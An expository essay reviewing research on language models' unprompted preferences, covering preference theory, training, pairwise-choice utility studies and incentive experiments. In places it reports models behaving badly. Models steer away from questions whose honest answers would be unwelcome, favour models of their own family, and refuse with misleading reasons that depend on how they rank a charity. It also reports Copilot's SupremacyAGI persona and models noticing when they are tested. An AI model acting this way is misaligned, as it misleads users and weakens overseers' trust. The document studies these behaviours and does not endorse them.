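# Where Spontaneous Preferences and Opinions Come From in Learning Systems

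## What is a spontaneous preference, and what would explain one?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models to answer questions and carry out tasks, so nearly everything a model writes responds to someone's request. Researchers have recently begun to record what models do when they are given no request, or when they can choose between two tasks. The models show what look like tastes, favouring some subjects, tasks and opinions over others. In some cases nobody asked for the leaning or, as far as anyone can tell, meant to produce it. Explaining these leanings is partly an engineering problem, but it is also a new form of an old puzzle about how any creature that learns comes to want one thing rather than another.

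In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that they had some free time and let each write 20 essays on any subject, in any style. One of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, then sorted all 400 essays by tone, including its own, and labeled 84% "contemplative". Memory was the most common subject, with 38 essays, followed by attention with 28. The counts pool all 20 models, so they reflect a shared leaning rather than any single model's fixation.

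If one model keeps coming back to memory, an explanation has to account for why it chooses memory rather than football or tax law, and why this model in particular does so. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) reports that model families produced different kinds of text when given minimal, topic-neutral inputs. GPT-OSS, a family from OpenAI, produced mostly programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%). Meta's Llama leaned towards literary writing, DeepSeek often turned to religion, and Qwen wrote multiple-choice questions. All of these models learned from what people write, so the fact that people write a lot about memory is not enough to explain why one model keeps returning to it.

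The repetition may also be a verbal habit rather than a preference. Every model in *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. It would be odd to infer from this that Gemma 3 likes pleas. Counting what a model produces cannot distinguish a habit from a preference. To tell them apart, researchers have to offer the model a choice between the favoured subject and another one.

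### Preference, desire, opinion, value, goal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent rates X above Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not follow him. Researchers who study machines have more reason to, because defining preference by choice lets them ask what a model prefers without first settling whether it feels anything. Wang and colleagues use such a definition, treating a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another.

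The word "stable" matters there. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets with nearly equal expected values of about four dollars. People who chose one bet often bid more for the other. If the way people are asked can reverse their ranking, they may not have had a ranking before they were asked.

Preferences are also usually required to be transitive, meaning that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The best-known argument for this involves a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. A dealer can trade with her indefinitely, and each time she gets back to the stamp she started with, she has lost thirty cents. Real people may well have circular preferences, so a circle doesn't prove that a chooser has no preferences, but an observer can predict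 little from preferences that contain many circles.

Desiring something involves more than ranking it above an alternative, since a person can prefer Lisbon to Vienna without booking a trip to either. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that defines desire by its role in producing action together with belief, and not by any particular feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) treats this action-based view as the most widely held and also describes rival theories that tie desire to pleasure, to seeing something as good, to attention or to learning. A few simple cases show how much these theories differ.

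On the crudest action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This implies that a thermostat set to 20 degrees desires that temperature, and that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter. Defenders of the theory therefore also require that the creature be disposed to do whatever it *believes* will bring the thing about. The thermostat doesn't meet this requirement. If somebody opens a window, it keeps heating but never closes the window. It has a goal only in the engineer's sense of an outcome towards which a system steers, and the person who turned the dial chose that outcome.

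A chess program does better, because it compares many possible moves and plays the one it rates highest. It prefers keeping its queen to keeping a pawn, yet it will give up the queen if that wins the game. Philosophers would call the preference for the queen instrumental, since the queen matters only as a means, and would call winning the intrinsic end, the thing sought for itself. An interpretationist, who holds that a creature has desires if its behaviour as a whole makes good sense on that assumption, might say the program desires to win. Someone who thinks desire consists in dispositions to pleasure will disagree. When a game ends, an ordinary chess program does nothing to start another.

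Most of these doubts do not apply to a hungry rat. Hunger is a drive, an inborn internal signal that makes some outcomes rewarding, and the rat will go around obstacles and learn new routes to satisfy it. Theories on which desiring something means seeing it as good still have trouble with this case, because rats do not seem to represent anything as good. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder identifies desire with the learning itself. On his theory, to desire food is to use representations of food to drive reward-based learning. This implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires, which critics find hard to accept, but his theory is the one most directly relevant to machines that learn from rewards.

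A person's dislike of jazz can involve a preference, an opinion, a desire or a value. If she is offered a jazz record and another record and takes the other, that is a preference. If she also consistently maintains that jazz is aimless, she holds an opinion, which is a stable evaluative judgement that she asserts as her own. She can have the preference without this opinion, since she may think jazz is a great art and still leave the room when it plays. If she asks a café owner to change the record, she is acting on a desire. If her dislike follows from a broader standard that she also applies to novels and buildings, such as a love of order, that standard is a value.

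A model that writes about memory when left alone has shown, at most, a preference. Its essays don't show whether it would go out of its way to pursue the subject.

### How a language model comes to be

Developers start with a network, which is a very large array of adjustable numbers called weights, and a very large body of text called the corpus. The network takes in a stretch of the text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). A training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a slightly higher probability. Repeating this across the corpus is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

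Predicting the next token is nearly trivial for "The cat sat on the" but harder for other texts. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a mystery novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. To do well on such passages, a network has to learn plots, formulas and the styles of particular authors. But the resulting base model has no settled character of its own. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because texts often contain such lists. If a researcher presents the same question as part of a transcript between a user and an assistant, the base model writes the assistant's reply.

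Post-training turns that trick into a lasting role. OpenAI described the method in its early 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. It first trained a model on sample conversations written by people. It then had 40 contractors rank different answers and used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more probable, to push the model towards the kind they favoured. Since people cannot score every answer during training, developers commonly train a second network, called the reward model, on the human comparisons and use its scores as the reward. Human preferences thus enter a language model through both the writings in the corpus and the judgements behind the rewards.

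A model's persona is the character it enacts. Early descriptions of the assistant persona asked for something helpful, honest and harmless, which leaves most of a personality open, including whether it is dry or effusive. Companies have since specified more of the persona, but models do not always stay in it. In February 2024, users found that a leading question could make Microsoft's Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI and demand that they kneel. The same chatbot had played two characters with very different apparent wishes. When a model shows a taste, that taste may therefore belong only to the helpful assistant and disappear when the model plays someone else, or it may be present in every character the network can play.

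The software usually draws each token at random according to the network's probabilities, so the same prompt yields different answers on different runs. A model's preference for a subject is a bias in those probabilities, and we can learn almost nothing about it from a single essay.

### Three senses of "spontaneous"

People who call a model's preference spontaneous may mean that it is unprompted, in the sense that the current instruction does not supply its content. This is partly a matter of degree, because no instruction is completely free of suggestion. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), the experimenters gave each model the free choice in three wordings, a hundred times each, partly because they were concerned that a charged word such as "freedom" would skew the answers. "Free time" could well skew them too, by prompting the kind of reflective essay that people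 write about leisure.

Or they may mean that the trainers did not intend the preference, whether or not anybody can find its cause. An unprompted preference can still be intended. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a process it calls character training to give Claude a personality, and one of the statements it trained Claude to associate with itself was "I am interested in ethics". If Claude turns to ethics when it is free to write about anything, Anthropic's training led it there, even though no instruction in the conversation mentioned the subject.

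The strongest claim is that a preference is self-originated, meaning that its content doesn't come from any earlier preference, instruction or training signal. A preference can be unprompted and unintended without being self-originated. Suppose the parents of the woman who dislikes jazz played it at every breakfast of her childhood, hoping she would come to love it. Her dislike is unprompted now, and her parents intended the opposite, but it plainly comes from those breakfasts. Qwen's multiple-choice questions may be a similar case. Presumably nobody wanted the model to write exam questions unasked, and the behavior may well come from training data with a lot of exams in it, though Kwon and Zou's results do not by themselves establish the cause.

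Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences they found "emergent", meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. This is a claim about what the trainers intended. The researchers had no access to the base models and acknowledge that they cannot tell which preferences arose in pretraining, so their evidence leaves open whether all of these preferences came from the corpus.

Whether any desire is self-originated remains in dispute. Philosophers largely agree that an instrumental desire arises when someone who already wants one thing works out that another would help bring it about. Intrinsic desires, for things wanted for their own sake, are harder to explain. Some hedonists hold that there is only one, the desire for pleasure, and that it is innate. Schroeder thinks new ones grow out of old ones by association, as when a baby that wants a full stomach and a dry bottom comes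 to want its mother's presence for its own sake. Michael Smith proposes that believing one would want something if one were rational tends to produce the want. A desire formed this way seems closest to self-originated, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is difficult to distinguish from one that merely puts into practice an older desire to be rational or moral.

### Four questions about one behaviour

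Even with the senses of "spontaneous" kept apart, the question "where does this want come from?" has several kinds of answer. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), separated four questions that biologists can ask about anything an animal does. If they ask why a rat eats, for example, there are four answers, which can all be true together. One describes the mechanism, the signals in the gut and brain that make the rat start eating. Another describes development, how this rat came to eat these foods in the course of its life. A third gives the function, which is that eating keeps the rat alive to breed. The last gives the evolutionary history, the stages through which the rat's ancestors acquired the behaviour.

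In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues applied the scheme to machines, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* presents it as a way to organise research on how machines behave. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. Some of the questions transfer better than others.

The questions of mechanism and development both apply in full. For a model that keeps writing about memory, the mechanism is whatever in the weights makes that subject more probable. The philosopher John Pollock calculated that a brain storing its preferences pair by pair would need at least a billion billion separate facts to encode what about three hundred desires could generate. If a network's choices over many pairs turn out to be orderly, something similarly compact may produce them. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats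 development as a question about engineering, meaning the datasets, architecture and training methods. Researchers can study this more easily in machines than in animals, because a developer can save a copy of the network at each stage and check when the preference appeared, or retrain it without the texts suspected of causing it.

The concept of function needs more care when applied to machines. A machine's behaviour affects how common the machine becomes, so a company may keep a friendly tone because customers like it. But a particular quirk need not have a function. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to avoid tedious work, which they remark seems to go against the commercial interest of the companies that make them.

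Evolutionary history applies to models only by analogy, since models do not breed. Engineers reuse data, designs and training methods from one model in the next, and commercial incentives influence which models get successors. The analogy also does not cleanly separate evolution from learning. A rat is born with hunger, a product of natural selection, and then learns what to eat. A network normally starts pretraining from random weights, with no counterpart to hunger, so training has to supply the counterparts of both what the rat inherits and what it learns. Pretraining can reasonably be compared to a childhood or to the history of a species, and the choice changes what one expects to find.

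Some disagreements about machine preferences come from confusing Tinbergen's questions with one another. Saying that a model "just got it from the internet" may correctly explain how a preference developed, but it doesn't explain the mechanism behind it. Nor do any of the questions require a want to have no source. A complete set of answers about the rat would trace its hunger to genes, ancestors and an empty stomach, and nobody would conclude that the rat wasn't really hungry.

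## Do present models have preferences nobody asked for?

Experimenters test a model's preferences by offering it two options and recording which one it picks. They do this for many pairs, usually several times each because answers vary from run to run. They then have a table of percentages showing, for example, that the model picked A over B 90% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. A list of 500 options contains 124,750 pairs, so researchers usually test only some of them. They then fit a utility model, which gives each option a single score, and use the scores to predict the choices they didn't test.

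### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model is a common choice. It gives each option a score, written θ, and takes the probability that the chooser picks option i over option j to be

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj)).

When two options have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being chosen. As the gap between their scores widens, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option approaches one. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

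Researchers often convert these scores into Elo points, the units of chess ratings. The formula then becomes 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the gap in points. For a gap of 600 points, d/400 is 1.5 and 10^(−1.5) is about 0.032, so the probability is 1/1.032, or about 97%. A gap of 200 points gives 76%. Adding 1,000 points to every option would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the gaps. A model that disliked every task on a list could therefore get the same scores as one that liked them all.

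Thurstonian models, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, treat the value of an option as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the mean of x is one unit higher and each variance is 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. With variances of 2 it falls to 69%. The extra numbers allow for a chooser who is steady about some options and erratic about others.

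Even random choices will yield scores, so researchers have to check how well the scores fit the choices. One check is to count circles like the stamp collector's. Someone who chose among three options by tossing a coin for each pair would produce a circle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time. A much lower rate shows that the choices follow some order, but not what the order is based on. For example, a program that always took the option with the shorter description would hardly ever produce a circle, but we wouldn't credit it with any view about the options.

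### Ranking states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstonian models to the choices of 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias towards the first.

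Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of options and found that the largest models had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1% of them. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, made choices that fitted a single set of scores more closely. More capable models also had more similar rankings, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data.

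Some of the rankings are ones that no company would plausibly have ordered. By the researchers' calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred this rate from many smaller choices. GPT-4o compared outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries, and for each country the researchers fitted a curve,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. Since ln 1 is zero, one Japanese life is worth b for Japan. Setting the American curve equal to that value and solving for N gives e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a_US) American lives.

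The exponent makes such rates unstable. If the number of lives at stake barely affects a model's preferences, a is small, and a slight difference in b produces an enormous rate. One rate in the chart for the wellbeing of named individuals reaches 6.4 × 10^21, which looks more like an artefact of the curve than a real valuation of a person. The evidence therefore supports the direction of GPT-4o's preference better than its size.

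These rankings are less sensitive to wording than one might expect. *Utility Engineering* tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, rephrased questions and different labels for the options, and with the question buried in long software logs. The rankings from the different versions correlated strongly with one another.

However, these are all stated preferences. No model received the coffee mug, and a model could produce an orderly ranking by predicting what a thoughtful person would probably say. Testing whether such a ranking motivates anything requires a different kind of experiment.

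### One ranking or several

Choices can be orderly without coming from a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven models every possible pair of items within each of four 50-item lists. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

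Suppose a chooser picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If these choices come from one ranking plus the same amount of noise on every option, A should beat C at least 80% of the time, because A is further ahead of C than B is. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of this rule. In nearly every case, the shortfall was too large to attribute to chance, and inconsistencies remained when the researchers compared only trials with the same wording and order of options. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

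Mazeika and colleagues used a version of the Thurstonian model that avoids part of this criticism. It allows some options to be noisier than others, and unequal noise can break the 80% rule even when there is only one ranking. But it cannot produce a circle of majorities like the one involving the athlete, because in that model the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

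Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several internally consistent rankings. A committee can vote in circles in the same way even if every member has a clear order of preference. One ranking was enough to explain Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers required nearly five and the human respondents' between two and three. The researchers suggest that models inherit conflicting values from the many people who wrote the training text and judged the answers. That may be right for the dilemmas, but OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations also required nearly five rankings, and those questions don't involve values. Patchy knowledge or competing rules of thumb could produce the same pattern.

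Models are also inconsistent when they estimate what somebody else wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should be willing to pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers departed from this arithmetic so much that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

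The disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Chawla and colleagues tested models of modest size, and Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest circular preferences in the largest models. The options also differed. It is easy to rank an asteroid strike below a coffee mug, but two mediocre jokes may be too close to rank consistently. A single ranking can also predict most choices and still miss a pattern in the rest. In Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting, which leaves about one choice in 18 unexplained.

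### Political and moral opinions

A model forced to answer "A" or "B" about a policy reveals a preference, but it expresses an opinion only if it asserts the view as its own.

The forced answers are fairly orderly. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare 150 proposals for American policy, on subjects such as healthcare and immigration, and found that the models' rankings clustered together. They interpret this as consistent with earlier reports that models lean left. They also plotted politicians' views on the same chart, but they had Llama 3.3 70B play each politician to get those views, so the distances between models and politicians depend on how Llama portrayed the politicians. In Zhou and Ackerman's tests, rankings of policies predicted 92.1% of the held-back choices, the lowest figure for any of their four subjects. The highest was 98.6%, for religion.

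Models' moral priorities seem more stable than their decisions in particular cases. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. The paper reports that individual decisions changed when the researchers removed the model's memory of earlier cases, shuffled the cases or swapped the two descriptions. Shuffling and swapping had little effect on how much weight models gave to attributes such as age and drinking, though Gemini 2.0 Flash was a partial exception.

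Users can also easily overrule a model's first answer. *Right vs. Right* (2024) gave models dilemmas between two defensible values, then repeated each dilemma with a statement that the value they hadn't chosen should take priority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched 83.1% of the time and GPT-4o 71.0%, so an experimenter who hints at an answer will often get it. These models are now old, and switching doesn't show that they had no view to begin with. A doctor may perform an operation on a patient who wants it even though she would refuse it herself.

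Models may also decline to state a view that their choices imply. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. Companies have reasons to encourage this reticence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. A model trained to be even-handed could rank policies consistently when forced to choose but decline to take sides in conversation, so it would have political preferences without political opinions.

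### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues tried to measure more than stated preferences by making their 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In their first experiment, a model chose between two versions of one task, one with exactly twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, like converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, like writing crossword clues or inventing silly meanings for acronyms.

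To distinguish an aversion to tedium from a preference for writing less, Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that needed the same amount of output. Models usually chose the short version of a task more often when the work was tedious. More capable models showed a stronger aversion to tedium. The correlation between capability and this aversion was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the latter could be chance in a group that small (p = 0.10).

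In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora users. The researchers made the other 20, which they call "leisure" questions, by letting models write freely and then having a language model invent a casual question that each piece might answer. For example, an essay about the hidden complexity of fungi led to a question asking what was so special about fungi.

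Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions first, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests to explain a concept or fix a problem came next. All 20 models gave strongly negative scores to requests for recommendations and ethical judgements. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically over 600 points, which means the model would choose the favourite over the least favourite about 97 times out of 100.

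The leisure result has a weakness, because a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the rest. The two groups therefore differ in authorship as well as subject. The prompt used to generate the leisure questions asked for messy, casual questions like real ones, which reduces the difference but may not remove it. Researchers could test whether models like the subjects or just the way models write by having a language model rewrite the 180 human questions and then repeating the experiment.

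Wang and colleagues then had the models label a larger set of questions on 15 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Converting their Elo figures into probabilities gives a sense of scale:

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of beating a comparable question at the reference level |
|---|---|---|
| Much room for a helpful answer | +204 | 76% |
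| High risk of causing harm | −120 | 33% |
| Honest answer likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

They call the avoidance of unwelcome truths covert sycophancy because they think training that once made models flatter users now makes them avoid subjects on which honesty would hurt. The name goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since no user was waiting for the answer and a model that picks another question hasn't misled anyone. The labels are also uncertain. Agreement among the 20 models that supplied them was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all 20 models showed the aversion, so one company's training methods are unlikely to be responsible.

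The third experiment used descriptions of professional work from GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI compiled to test models on economically valuable jobs. The models had to choose a task and begin it, and the researchers cut them off after 300 tokens without warning. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. The models agreed less about jobs than about questions. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, the median for a pair of models was 0.79 for categories of question and 0.53 for sectors of the economy.

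#### The pull of the first option

Many of these models are strongly biased towards either the first option listed or the second. Buchanan and Foster (2026) write in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that an unbiased chooser should pick each of two labels half the time if both stand for the same option. Wang and colleagues found biases far from this even split. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between jobs, its bias towards the first was equivalent to 964 Elo points, which gives odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first job when the model has no other preference between the two.

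Wang and colleagues presented the options in random order and estimated position bias as a separate term in the Bradley-Terry model, so the bias should not distort the rankings much. It does weaken their claim that more capable models are more coherent. They counted circular preferences in the raw choices, where a model that always picks the first option appears to choose at random. When they left out the most biased models, the trend became weaker for the Quora questions and was no longer statistically detectable for the jobs. They defend including those models because incoherent choices are incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave, but it makes the trend weaker evidence that more capable models have better-ordered preferences.

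### Models with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models as agents without giving them options to choose between. Each model had three runs of ten cycles and could use tools. The software returned each cycle's closing note to the model at the start of the next cycle. The model could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply.

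In seven of the runs, the model chose a project for itself. One run of OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies and devised an algorithm in which "negative pheromones" mark routes to avoid. It wrote a simulation to test the idea, then looked for bugs in the code, which it could not run. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong and revised the experiment. The remaining seven runs were more philosophical. Claude Opus 4.1 began one of them with the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one, and concluded that its own identity was more like a jazz improvisation than a ship.

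All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 led to projects, and all three runs of Opus 4.1 led to philosophy. Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider treats the consistency as a sign of stable tendencies, but three runs per model is a very small sample. He also set the randomness of the models' output close to zero, which would make repeated runs similar anyway.

A more basic objection is that "do what you want" is itself an instruction. Szeider's system prompt also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it existed in cycles, which gave the model its own existence as a topic. The operator also supplied ideas. When Opus 4.1 asked about the "win condition" of their exchange, the operator answered that the game could not be infinite because he was mortal, and the model then concluded that finitude creates meaning.

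The objection explains what the models had in common better than it explains their differences. All six read the same prompt, so something in the models must partly account for why GPT-5 built things while Opus 4.1 philosophised. Szeider thinks the behaviour most plausibly comes from training on human text, and he does not claim that the models are self-aware. He also reports that no agent asked for greater capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session.

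The same objection applies more strongly to Wang and colleagues' free essays, because their main finding is a similarity between models, the contemplative tone of 336 of the 400 essays. The models behaved differently when the researchers gave them a terminal and web access: Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The contemplative tone may therefore come more from essay-writing than from the models. The leisure questions offer some evidence against this, because models also favoured reflective subjects when asked only which question they would prefer to answer.

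### Claude's preferences in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on its own tests, with each major Claude model. Wang and colleagues note that the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos include revealed preferences, but only for Claude models and only for five task features: helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, urgency and agency (how much room a task gives for independent action).

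The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 also described conversations between two copies of the model with no task to perform. Without being asked to, the copies tended to drift towards discussing consciousness and then into expressing gratitude and spiritual joy. But each copy's reply became the other's prompt, so a slight initial leaning could have grown with every exchange, and the end of the conversation may exaggerate how strong it was.

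To study Claude Mythos Preview's preferences, Anthropic compared 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs. *Task Preferences*, an outside summary of the results, reports that helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted what the tested models preferred. Of the models compared, Mythos Preview had the preferences that correlated most strongly with difficulty. It was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency.

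Anthropic intended at least some of Claude's preferences, including its preference for helpful and harmless tasks and its interest in ethics. *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. But a preference for difficult work could be either part of the character Anthropic was aiming for or a by-product of rewarding models for solving hard problems.

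Experiments on how models treat one another offer a clearer candidate for an unintended preference. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) placed five models in situations where they could help or protect other models, for example by supporting one that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models of their own family than for others. Neither company had an obvious reason to want this. Cassel and colleagues call the consideration "apparent" because they cannot easily tell whether concern for the other model caused the behaviour.

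The cards also contain interviews with models about their own circumstances, which are weaker evidence of preference than choices between tasks. *Section 5*, from the same outside summary, reports that Mythos Preview's answers were less formulaic than those of earlier models and harder to nudge. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, answered questions about its welfare as if Anthropic had trained it on how to answer them. His *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* adds that what models say about their inner lives depends heavily on the setting, and that an interview with Anthropic's staff is one setting among many. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he found "few surprises" in the welfare assessment in the card for the still newer Claude Mythos 5.2.

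Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, which could affect every result of this kind. Wang and colleagues reply that their models had to do the work they chose, and that it was far from obvious which choice a tester would approve of. The second reply is stronger. A model that suspects it is in a welfare interview can guess what sort of answer would sound thoughtful, but it is much less clear what it would gain, or expect to gain, by converting 40 numbers into Roman numerals instead of 80 while writing the longer list of crossword clues.

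## Do these preferences guide behaviour, or only answers?

Researchers have ranked language models' preferences by prompting the models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The preferences in these rankings may have no effect on what a model does, just as someone who prefers Lisbon to Vienna may never book a trip to either. The rankings don't show whether a model would act differently if one of the outcomes depended on its work.

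### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman offered seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, prizes for good work. Each prize was an outcome the model had ranked highly, typically something like saving 1,000 people of a particular nationality from terminal illness or saving 60 giant pandas. The rankings were fitted separately for each model and covered religions, animal species, countries and policies. They had predicted about 94% of the choices held back from the fitting.

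Each model then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries, one to win funding for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third.

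Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the prizes. Excluding ties, they chose the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. Across all 8,400 pairs, none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

A null result like this could also arise if the models were already doing their best, or if the judges couldn't recognise better work. Zhou and Ackerman therefore reran the competition with one charitable cause as the prize, and in half of the prompts they stressed that it was important to perform well. Entries written with this encouragement won 76.8% of the time. The encouragement made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, while a favoured prize made them 1.6 words longer. Entries from models told they were "world-class" at the task,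 instead of "skilled", took 61.2% of the wins.

The incentive effect still did not appear when the gap between the two prizes was larger, or when the models could reason before writing their essays. Essays written for a favoured prize won only 48.6% of the time against essays written with the ordinary prompt, whereas exhorting the models had produced essays that easily beat the ordinary ones.

The result is reassuring about some of the odder rankings. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe. If that ranking guided behaviour, a model might write a worse grant proposal when the money would go to Europeans. The experiment found no sign of this, and the confidence interval is consistent with only a small average effect.

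It is harder to conclude that the models have no desires about these outcomes. An exhortation is an instruction to write better, and post-training rewards models for following instructions. A prize works only if the model connects better writing with the outcome and the outcome then affects its effort. The success of exhortation therefore shows that the judges could detect better work, but not how strong a motive would have to be to improve the writing. A surgeon who operates as carefully on her enemies as on her friends can still care which of them recovers. Similarly, a model trained to do good work for anyone who asks might keep its effort steady even if it cares about the outcome.

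The prizes were also hard to believe. A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* pointed out that a task is hard to keep realistic when the model is told that human lives depend on an essay. The reply was that a more elaborate scenario might hint at what the experimenters wanted, and that other researchers could try different scenarios.

One of the study's results suggests that consequences can affect a model's work. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that companies had probably trained models to oppose, so the aversion is likely intended, but the models wrote worse entries without being told to.

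### Advice, refusals and effort

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute looked for effects in a wider range of behaviour. They asked five unnamed models from two companies to compare pairs drawn from 72 possible recipients of donations, and separately to put 36 of the recipients in order. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 or more for every model.

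In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to support. Their advice closely matched their rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. This matters to anyone who asks a model for advice about charities, but it is weak evidence that the preferences motivate the models. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and a model could answer both from the same stored judgement without being motivated by it. The researchers also told the models that they understood the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

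The refusals are more interesting because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five refused more often when a request for advice involved a recipient they favoured less. Three of them also gave different reasons for refusing. They called the choice a personal one in 96% to 99% of refusals about their favourite recipients, but in only 51% to 61% of refusals about their least favourite, where they appealed more often to neutrality. A user reading one of these refusals could not tell that it depended on how the model ranked the charity.

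These are correlations, as Slama and colleagues acknowledge, and a third factor could produce them. For example, a model might rank a controversial charity low and also give cautious answers about it, without the ranking causing the caution.

The effects nearly disappeared when the models had to perform a task. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they favoured the recipient, one was slightly less accurate and two showed no clear relationship. The largest improvement was from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427. On longer tasks that required web searches or breaking into practice computer systems, no model did significantly better for its favourites, but there were too few trials to detect a small difference.

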